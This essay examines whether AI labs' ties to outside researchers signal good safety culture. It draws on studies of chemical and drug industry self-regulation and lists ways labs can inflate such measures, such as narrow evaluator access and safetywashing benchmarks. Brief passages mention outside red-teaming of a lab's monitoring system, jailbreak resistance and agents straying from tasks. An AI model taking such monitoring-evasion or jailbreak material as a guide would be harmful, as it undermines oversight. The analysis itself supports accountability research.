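The last row will be the most valuable, because the auditor is neither the lab nor a scorecard's author. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as the Future of Life Institute explains. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

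The analyst would then measure ties in one period, such as January to June, and outcomes over the following twelve months. This order keeps the analyst from counting ties that a lab formed to repair its reputation after a failure, though it can't prove that ties cause good practice. The analyst should also test whether good practice predicts later ties. If it does so more strongly than ties predict later good practice, labs may be inviting outsiders in once they have something good to show.

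Comparing changes within each lab can be written as a simple model:

*practice* (lab *i*, next period) = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *β* × *ties* (lab *i*, this period) + error

The constant *a*ᵢ for each lab absorbs anything about the lab that doesn't change, such as its founders or parent company. The constant *b*ₜ for each period absorbs whatever affects all labs equally, such as a new law. The coefficient *β* then shows whether a lab's practice improves after it adds ties, compared with the other labs over the same period. An invented example with two labs shows why including these constants can reverse the result.

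| | Ties, first period | Ties, second period | Practice after first period | Practice after second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10 | 14 | 60 | 62 |
| Lab B | 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 |

In either period, the lab with more ties has much better safety practice. But Lab A added four ties and improved by 2 points, while Lab B added none and improved by 5. The estimate of *β* is (2 − 5)/4, or −0.75 points per tie. A scorecard published once would show only that Lab A is ahead. The method doesn't control for causes that change over time within one lab, such as a new chief executive or a sudden rise in revenue, so the analyst should record those too.

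Different people should code ties and outcomes, and the outcome coders should not see the evidence on ties. If a lab has disclosed nothing, the analyst can run the test twice, once assuming the worst and once the best, and report both results. It would also help to include an outcome with no obvious connection to ties, such as how a lab handles users' private data. If ties predict privacy practices as well as they predict safety testing, the measure of ties probably reflects the lab's size, its openness or the raters' general opinion of it.

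Nine labs over six half-years would provide 54 rows, but rows from the same lab resemble each other, so the effective sample size is closer to nine than to 54. To account for this, the analyst can randomly reassign the tie histories among the labs thousands of times, rerun the analysis each time, and count how often the result is as strong as the real one. The analyst should state in advance which tie measure will be the main one, how public weights will be treated, and what value of *β* would count as failure. If data collection began with ties from the first half of 2027, the first Illinois audits could provide an outcome during 2028.

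## Whether similar ties predicted conduct in other industries

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and even then there will be only about nine labs to compare. Older industries have many more firms and longer records. In some of them, companies had to report their conduct to a government agency whether or not they joined a voluntary safety programme. Those reports measure conduct separately from the signal being tested, which the AI scorecards mostly did not do.

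### Responsible Care

The best-studied programme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in October 1989. A few years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

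According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required procedures but set no targets, so a firm could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves each year. A board member called the arrangement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

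The programme could still have worked, because executives met regularly and leading firms could use the meetings to embarrass poor performers and share what they knew about cutting waste. But it could also have acted as a "smoke screen" that made poor performers look like everyone else.

King and Lenox measured each plant's performance using the emissions it had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted a plant's emissions from its number of employees, separately for each year and branch of the industry, and treated the difference between actual and predicted emissions as its performance. Their data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.

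Firms were more likely to join the programme if they were large, well known, or polluted more than others of their size and sector. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. They concluded that the programme had probably not helped, but were more cautious about saying that it had done harm.

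King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2. They suggest that the programme may have led to more improvement among non-members by drawing attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

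### Firms that chose to join

Comparing members with non-members can't show what joining does, because firms choose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it is if firms that struggle to cut pollution join for the help, and better than it is if firms that were going to clean up anyway join for the publicity.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that participation in self-regulation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

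Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method relies on instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins the programme but have no other effect on the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would put its Louisiana plant in the programme too, but that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana.

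Suppose that 60% of plants with a sister plant under pressure are in the programme, compared with 40% of other plants, and that the first group pollutes 3% more. If the pressure affects these plants only through membership, a 20-point difference in membership produced the 3%. Membership itself must then raise pollution by 3%/0.2, or 15%. (These numbers are invented, and the real calculation uses several such factors at once.)

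Firms with one plant have no sister plants, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other factors, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Such a firm had presumably joined for the lobbying and other services, and entered the environmental programme later as an existing member.

The method fails if a factor used as an instrument affects pollution in some other way. For instance, Dow might apply lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana. The economists ran tests that can expose some bad instruments, but no test can prove that an instrument is good. Even so, two studies with different methods found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

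### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that participation cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year. A simpler method, matching each member plant with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

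The larger figure is somewhat doubtful. In slides on their study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. Their model implies that the member plants would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at the other plants. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The matched estimate implies a fall from about 2.25 to 1.59, or roughly 30%, which is easier to believe and still a large benefit.

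The economists attribute the difference between the accident and pollution results to what each firm stood to gain. Fewer accidents meant lower insurance and liability costs, and managers could prevent many accidents by paying more attention. The programme made chief executives sign a yearly safety report and answer to their peers at quarterly meetings. Cutting pollution often required new equipment, and firms gained little from it because the law did not limit several of the chemicals.

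Someone judging a company from outside wants to know whether members behave better than non-members, even if joining didn't cause the difference.

| Comparison | Pollution | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|---|
| All member plants with all others | Higher | 1.59 against 1.12 |
| Members with similar non-members | Higher | 0.66 fewer |
| Estimated effect of joining | 15.9% higher | 2.99 fewer |

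Overall, members' plants were dirtier and had more accidents than nonmembers' plants. Among plants of similar size and type, membership was a sign of fewer accidents but not of less pollution. Similarly, a tie may be a good sign only among labs with similar resources and similarly capable models, and only for some kinds of conduct.

### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox suspected that the programme needed sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who could investigate individual firms. From 2005 the association required members to hire independent auditors. This tested only part of their idea, because outsiders now checked firms but still had little power to punish them.

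In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at member plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same period and found no statistically discernible effect on average.

In a preliminary draft under the same title, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that member plants cut more pounds of emissions than other plants in a simple comparison, but cut them no faster in percentage terms. If one plant goes from 200 pounds to 150 and another from 100 to 75, both have cut a quarter, though the first has cut twice as many pounds. They also found weak signs of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed more time.

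The scope of the audits probably explains much of the result. Auditors visited headquarters and a sample of plants to check that the company had a system for setting environmental goals and could demonstrate progress, but they did not certify any level of emissions. The programme had also become less distinctive, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

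Certification did not visibly reduce accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same before-and-after comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, though, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

The trade association's figures are more favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024) reports that companies in the programme are four times safer than American manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the wider chemical industry. It also reports 19% fewer of the most serious process accidents, such as leaks and fires, over five years.

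These figures may well be accurate, but they can't show that the programme works. The members supplied the data, and the association did not compare members with non-members of similar size that made similar products. Without that comparison, a fall over time proves little. In King and Lenox's data, the whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, while members improved more slowly than non-members.

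Responsible Care seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. If outsiders had become more willing to believe that an accident was one firm's fault, the programme achieved much of what its founders wanted, regardless of its effect on pollution.

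### Drug companies that wrote with academics

The most favourable evidence comes from a study of drug companies, which also used the measure closest to one used for AI labs. In *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, Cockburn and Henderson (1998) measured how often drug company scientists wrote papers with publicly funded researchers. They called this "connectedness" and found that better-connected firms did better at discovering drugs.

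The working paper *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1997) measured performance as important patents per dollar of research spending. A later review, *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Cockburn and Henderson, 2001), put the productivity differences associated with connectedness at up to 30%. One measure it tracked was the percentage of a firm's papers with university co-authors, which is almost the same as a lab's external share.

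Cockburn and Henderson hesitated to put much weight on the estimate because factors other than the ties could have raised productivity. Well-connected firms also employed more star scientists, whom the review defines as people with more than 25 papers in three years, and were more likely to promote scientists for their standing among academics. They may also have been better managed in ways nobody had measured.

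For a study of culture, however, the link with promotion is the most encouraging finding. It shows that outsiders can learn something about how a company treats its staff, which they rarely see directly, by counting co-authored papers. An analyst could check whether labs with a high external share also promote people for safety work that outsiders respect.

The productivity result doesn't carry over to safety. A drug company that works with good academics finds more drugs and earns more money, so both the tie and the outcome serve its commercial interest. Safety, however, sometimes requires a company to give up a product it has already paid for. The evidence that sponsored trials reach favourable conclusions more often than others also comes from the drug industry. A company could be excellent at finding drugs with academics and still be reluctant to publish the drugs' side effects.

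For AI labs, the closest equivalent of patents per dollar would be model capability per dollar. Joint research on how models work may also improve this measure.

### Good works as compensation

Ties could also be a sign of trouble. Kotchen and Moon (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, followed nearly 3,000 listed companies over 15 years and found that when companies do more harm, they also do more good. Their measure of good works goes beyond charitable giving to include community relations, the environment and human rights.

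In most of these areas, companies tended to make up for harm with good works of the same kind. A company with a bad environmental record, for example, did more for the environment. But in the working paper, Kotchen and Moon (2011) found that companies with governance problems increased their good works in most other areas instead of reforming their governance.

A lab that followed this pattern might respond to complaints about its board or its treatment of whistleblowers by funding outside research. The ties would be real and perhaps useful, but they would have increased because the lab's conduct had worsened. The pattern could also arise if growth or press attention brings a company more reports of both harm and good. The dates of a lab's ties can help separate these explanations.

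Good works can also affect how other people judge a company. *Crime, Punishment, and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, by Hong and Liskovich, examined companies that American prosecutors had pursued for bribing foreign officials. Companies with a better record of social responsibility paid about $2 million less in fines, although their bribes were no different and they had cooperated no more than the others. The prosecutors knew far more about these companies than a scorecard's reviewers know about a lab, so the reviewers are probably at least as easy to sway.

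### What the staff say

Any measure based on ties should be compared with simply asking employees. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides cite a survey of Transocean's crew, taken a few weeks before the 2010 well blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig the company operated. About 46% of those surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% felt there were not always enough people to do the work safely.

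People remember this survey because a disaster followed. We would also need results from rigs that had no accident to know whether such answers predict accidents. The 46% figure may have been normal. Still, the questions address safety culture much more directly than a count of joint papers does, and the crew answered them before the accident.

Labs could let an outside group survey their staff with the same questions each year and publish the percentages. An analyst could then test whether ties predict safety practice among labs whose staff gave similar answers. If ties don't predict it, they are worth using only for labs that refuse the survey. Embedded evaluators are well placed to run the survey, but terms like those Apollo accepted at OpenAI would need to change so that evaluators could publish what employees say.

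### Which parallels hold for AI labs

The evidence is mixed on whether voluntary programmes need sanctions and outside verification, which is the lesson usually drawn from Responsible Care.

| Case | Sanctions | Outside check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005, pollution | None used | None required | No improvement, perhaps more pollution |
| Responsible Care before 2005, accidents | None used | None required | Probably fewer accidents |
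| Responsible Care from 2005 | Weak | Auditors of management systems | No detectable change |
| Nuclear industry's own inspections | The regulator could shut a plant | The regulator | Reportedly much safer plants |
| Drug companies' papers with academics | None | None | More productive research |

Accidents seem to have fallen even without sanctions or outside checks, and outside checks alone had no detectable effect. The main evidence for sanctions comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But they rely on a single author, Joseph Rees, for the judgment that the institute succeeded, and they note that regulation had reduced competition between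 nuclear companies. Like nuclear companies then, AI labs are few, but they compete fiercely, and no agency inspects them as closely as the nuclear regulator inspects reactors.

The cases fit better with an explanation based on what a company gains from good conduct. Responsible Care probably worked where safer conduct also saved money, and drug companies profited directly from their academic ties. By analogy, ties to safety researchers should predict that a lab will fix jailbreaks and stop agents from straying outside their tasks, because customers want both. They should be much worse at predicting whether it will delay a profitable model. A study of labs should therefore separate outcomes that help the lab commercially from those that cost it money. The parallel is imperfect because a chemical explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its plant, whereas much of the damage from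 a misused or uncontrolled model may fall on people outside the lab.

How much a commitment reveals about a company also depends on how much it adds to what the company must already do when it joins. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that firms were more likely to join Responsible Care if air-pollution law already forced them to cut much of what they emitted. Joining required little extra of these firms, so it revealed little about them. Outside testing of AI models is also becoming less informative as more laws address it. An analyst should record what the law required of each lab on the date of each tie, and give credit mainly for what went beyond it.

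Unlike most ties between labs and researchers, Responsible Care before 2005 was a group of companies that assessed their own performance. Its nearest equivalents in AI are membership of the Frontier Model Forum and signatures on joint pledges, and the evidence from the chemical industry is a good reason to give those very little weight. That evidence is much less relevant to a lab that lets METR attack its monitoring system, because the programme did not then require chemical companies to give critics access.

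The certification studies are a closer match for audits of a lab's compliance with its own safety framework. Auditors who confirm that a company has a process may miss what the process produces. Tests of the safeguards themselves are more like measuring a chemical plant's emissions, although emissions can be measured more directly. The number of faults a red team finds depends on its skill and on how long the lab lets it test.

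Closeness to daily work also seems to have helped. Responsible Care's safety rules reached plant managers through self-audits and the chief executive's signature, and drug companies' academic ties affected who got promoted. A grant from a lab's philanthropy budget may never affect anyone who decides on a release, so it is worth recording which team at the lab holds each tie and whether that team can stop a launch. But an outsider who works closely with those people may also come to share their view of what is safe enough, which isn't a problem when the outcome being measured is a patent count.

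The statistical methods are harder to apply to AI labs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could use sister plants because chemical companies own many of them, but labs have nothing similar. Analysts could instead use random selection by evaluators who get more requests than they can handle. METR has already declined to evaluate at least one model partly for lack of capacity. If such evaluators drew lots to decide which models to test, analysts could compare what labs did about the tested models with what they did about the untested ones. After enough draws, the difference would show whether outside testing improves practice. It would not show whether labs that ask for testing have a better safety culture, since every lab in the draw would have asked.

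## How labs can inflate the measures and how to detect it

Most ties let the lab make choices such as which of its models an evaluator tests. A lab that knows what a scorecard counts can therefore provide more of it without becoming more careful. Drawing lots to select the models would take that choice away from the lab.

### Four ways a measure stops working

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in the data is likely to break down when people start using it to control what happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

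The regressional variant comes from noise. A lab with an unusually high count of ties probably has a good safety culture, but it has probably also been lucky, for instance by having an office near a university. If a share *r* of the variation between labs reflects culture and the rest is noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate for a lab is the average plus *r* times its distance from the average. If *r* is one half, a lab that scores 20 points above the average should be estimated at 10 points above it.

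In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. A lab that goes from two outside evaluators to six probably gets more scrutiny. But a lab with 200 can't give each of them deep access or answer all their questions, so the extra evaluators may add nothing.

The causal variant occurs when someone changes the measure and expects that to achieve the goal. Suppose labs invite evaluators because their managers are careful. A law that makes every lab host an evaluator will raise the number of placements and may well uncover faults, but it won't make managers more careful. Hosting will also no longer distinguish careful labs from the others.

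The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires someone whose aims differ from those of the person measuring. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that people in India bred cobras because British officials paid for dead ones. A lab would do much the same if it split a $1 million grant into twenty grants of $50,000 because a scorecard counted recipients.

Only the adversarial variant involves gaming. The other three can distort a ranking even when every lab is honest, and the regressional one is unavoidable with any imperfect measure.

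### Methods for each kind of tie

| What the lab does | What rises | Cost to the lab | Trace | Evidence at AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an outsider who did little to a paper | External share | Almost none | Contribution statements; interviews | Possible |
| Labels ordinary research as safety research | Number of safety papers | None | Results that improve with any better model | Documented for benchmarks |
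| Calls recruits fellows | Outside researchers hosted | Stipends and mentors' time | Where fellows work a year later | Frequent hiring documented, intent not |
| Announces money and pays late or never | Funding total | None until it pays | No named recipients; tax returns | Possible |
| Chooses agreeable partners | Partners and joint papers | Little | The same few names; rejected critics | Researchers report favouritism |
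| Gives access too short or narrow to find faults | Outside tests | A little staff time | Days and scope in the tester's report | Limits documented, intent not |
| Submits a different model from the one it releases | Test results | Extra tuning | A test of the released model | Documented at Meta |
| Sponsors events | Workshops supported | A modest fee | No critics on the programme, no joint work afterwards | Possible |

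"Possible" means that the method would work, not that no lab has used it.

Honorary authorship is probably the easiest method. Suppose a lab has 40 safety papers, ten of them with independent co-authors. If it adds one friendly professor to ten of the others, its external share rises from 25% to 50%. Recalculating the share without the lab's most frequent outside co-author brings it back to 25%. The professor may have done real work on those papers, but the coder now knows whom to ask about it.

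Author lists alone don't show how much each person contributed. *Frontier AI Auditing* has more than 40 authors, and its note on authorship covers people who wrote, researched or reviewed at least one section. This is honest, but readers can't tell who wrote a section from who only reviewed one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give more useful detail in *Safetywashing*, naming who led the technical work, who wrote the text and which three authors gave general advice.

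A coder who can't investigate every tie can pick some at random and ask the outside researcher in each what happened. If a fifth of a lab's many ties are empty, ten random interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one empty tie (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The lab must not know in advance which ties the coder will check.

Announcement dates are another easy check. A scorecard stops collecting evidence on a particular day, so a cluster of announcements in the weeks before it deserves scrutiny. So does an announcement that coincides with bad news. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted its fellowship on 6 April, hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. OpenAI must have designed the five-month programme earlier,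 but it could have chosen the day to announce it. The timing resembles the pattern Kotchen and Moon found, in which companies compensate for harm with good works, though one coincidence is weak evidence.

### Fellows who become employees

The OpenAI fellowship also shows how a label can mislead a coder. OpenAI pays the fellows a stipend and provides their computing and mentors, but OpenAI (2026) describes the fellowship as a programme for "external researchers, engineers, and practitioners" that supports independent research.

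Anthropic publishes more about what happens to its fellows. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic says over 35% of fellows in past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. According to a copy of one of its job postings, 25–50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, though Anthropic guarantees none. In another posting, Anthropic seeks applicants who would be interested in a full-time role. Mentors propose the projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them.

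Anthropic publishes these figures itself, so none of this is deceptive. The figures show that the programme is partly a route into the company. An observer who counts 200 fellows as 200 ties to independent researchers inflates the measure. The share of fellows hired is a minimum estimate of how many lacked independence, because those who hoped for an offer and didn't get one had the same reason to please the lab.

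### Late money and narrow access

Late or missing payments are hard to prove, as with OpenAI's Superalignment grants, because money missing from one tax return may have been paid another way. A coder should set a deadline for every announcement, such as 18 months, and move any money that has no confirmed recipient by then to a separate column. Labs can appeal by naming the recipients.

Access can also be late or incomplete. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for data, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount. After several papers had come out, someone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose. Anyone counting partnerships would still have credited the company from the day of the announcement.

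Bak-Coleman and colleagues call a collaboration "performative" when it serves the company's aims more than the research. In a current project on teenagers' well-being, Meta gives four selected research groups data about teenage users but forbids them to request the specific content those users saw. Meta's internal research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Without access to the content, the outside groups have no way to discover that harm, however careful their work. An AI lab would be doing something equivalent if it let an evaluator question a model but withheld the logs of what the model does inside the company.

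A company can also change its behaviour while outsiders are watching. During a joint study of the 2020 American election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content and did not disclose them at the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution. An embedded evaluator should therefore ask for monitoring settings from before, during and after the visit.

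These cases concern social media, but Meta has faced a similar accusation over AI. It submitted an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversational style, to LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on answers. The outsiders' votes were real, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the version they voted on differed substantially from the one Meta released.

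Short or narrow access can have the same effect, even if the lab isn't trying to inflate the measure. Suppose an evaluator who can see the relevant system has a 20% chance each week of finding a serious fault. The chance rises to 74% over six weeks. If the lab opens only a quarter of its systems and the fault is equally likely to be in any of them, the one-week chance falls to 5%. A scorecard would record one outside test in each case, so the coder also needs to know how many days the access lasted and which systems it covered.

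A lab can influence results through its choice of evaluator as well as through the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and recommends standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. A coder could ask evaluators whether a lab had approached them and then chosen someone else. Many won't be free to answer, but several separate accounts of the same lab doing this would be informative.

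### The FrontierMath contract

A lab can also benefit from a tie that the public doesn't know about. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the best models solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and the public learned only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

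According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

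Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 launch. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or could see them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* dates the disclosure of both the funding and the access to the day of the o3 announcement, but by Epoch's account, it disclosed the access later, in the clarification.

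Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about any of this. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, but Epoch didn't do so consistently, and an employee later acknowledged that the contributors it did tell weren't told which company. Some contributors had avoided discussing their problems by email to prevent leaks. Several people said afterwards that contributors might have refused to take part if they had known that a lab would have the answers.

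There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The Epoch employee said the two sides had a verbal agreement against it. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but could not vouch for it before testing the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Critics pointed out that a lab with the answers can benefit without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best.

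Epoch admitted that it had communicated badly, contacted contributors individually and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started. It also changed how it ran some tests. In a 2026 test on the hardest problems, Epoch's staff entered the questions and collected the answers themselves, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). The system solved 23 of the 48 problems. The o3 score is now out of date. *Calabi-Yau at 50* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable at about 90% on FrontierMath by the summer of 2026 and OpenAI's newest models slightly higher.

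Epoch AI's *Support Us* also lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. Payment for commissioned work may not count as a donation, so a coder still has to ask about contracts.

In November 2024 a coder would have found no document linking Epoch to OpenAI. The correct entry under funding would have been "unknown", not "no". The case also shows why a coder should ask what a contract forbids an outsider to disclose, including whether the contract exists.

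### Borrowed credibility and the safety label

METR has worried about making labs look better than they deserve. Before the embedded placements of 2026, someone writing for METR said in a public discussion of Anthropic's testing policy that the group did not want to "accidentally safety-wash". METR had already published a post partly to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the labs and would raise the alarm if it saw anything very concerning. It had described early trials as useful practice, done under non-disclosure agreements and without enough access for a proper evaluation.

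According to the same comment, METR would want to make clear when a test was missing because it lacked staff, so that nobody blamed the lab. But it thought labs' limited willingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. Anyone who simply counted the testers OpenAI named in 2026 would still credit METR with a test it chose not to run.

Research can similarly gain credibility from being called "safety" research. Ren and colleagues tested how much safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, using the weighted sum that best separates the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark, with each benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

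| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting misuse | −0.31 |
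| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |

Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks in the first four rows look like more tests of capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track capability and computing power. A lab can raise its scores on those by training a bigger model, and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. In one of their examples, Google DeepMind used part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety metric. That part correlates with capability at 0.77, and BBQ's creators had included it only for comparison.

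Ren and colleagues name three sources of the problem: companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and people assume that work by safety teams or famous safety researchers is safety research. The last, "safety by association", matters most for measuring ties. If a well-known outside safety researcher joins a paper on making models reason better, someone classifying papers may count it as both a safety paper and a joint one. Ren and colleagues' account of how author lists affect labels is plausible, but they measured benchmarks rather than papers and give no figure for how often this happens.

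A high correlation also doesn't make research worthless, since truthful models are safer in some ways even if truthfulness comes with scale. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post on the paper, concedes that a benchmark may not measure the property it is meant to test, but defends the correlations as a starting point for predicting which problems better models will solve anyway.

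*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label usually ranked models similarly. Those labelled as tests of refusal, safety detection or bias often did not, and some correlations were negative. This may be because safety has many parts, not because the tests are bad. So a benchmark that doesn't track capability may still be a weak measure of overall safety.

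Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a model could do well on the R-Judge test without using any judgement. The test has models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. A count of outside evaluations has a similar weakness, because an evaluator who passes every model adds as much to the count as one who can tell good models from bad.

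Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious when comparing a handful of labs. With seven models, two of their safety measures had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of randomly chosen sets of seven gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Researchers disagree about whether safetywashing requires intent. Some consider the word a personal attack on colleagues who sincerely care about safety. Others reply that most greenwashing involves no conscious plan, and that people working at a company can rationalise whatever suits it. A coder doesn't have to settle this, because the correction to the count is the same whether a lab mislabelled a paper deliberately or by habit.

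### Researchers the lab did not choose

The best check on all these methods is how a lab treats people it never invited. A lab can choose its partners, write their contracts and schedule their visits, but it can't choose who will test its public models or publish an unflattering result. Tolerating such people is also riskier for a careless lab than for a careful one, since there are more problems for them to find.

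*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms of service at the time prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some researchers responded by studying milder problems than they would have liked, or by sharing results only with close contacts.

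Longpre and colleagues asked labs to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the lab's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend the accounts of people doing such research. A lab could keep out attackers who claim to be researchers by letting trusted universities or nonprofits approve accounts, or by offering a transparent appeals process.

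They considered researcher access programmes a poor substitute because the lab decides who gets in. They also reported a strong impression among people doing this work that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's programmes. That impression is a reason to investigate but not a measurement, because it came from informal discussions they had with each other and with colleagues.

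Social media shows what can happen without such protection. Elon Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, after it reported that hate speech had increased on the platform. X also told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* was still calling on policymakers and developers to introduce safe harbours. It proposed protecting only auditors who follow established best practices, and warned against leaving a gap in liability. A coder should check each lab's current terms and keep a dated copy, because a lab can change them at any time.

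A case from autumn 2026 shows what else to record. On 23 October OpenAI closed the account of a well-known security researcher, known as log4j, for "Cyber Abuse". He had been using OpenAI's tools to examine the software on his own Samsung television, and said he had never used them to make attack tools. He lost access to about $500 of credit. After a public row, an OpenAI researcher said that such blocks were mostly accidental, because the boundary was hard to draw, and that the company was fixing the problem. On 3 November log4j posted an email in which OpenAI apologised and restored the account, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

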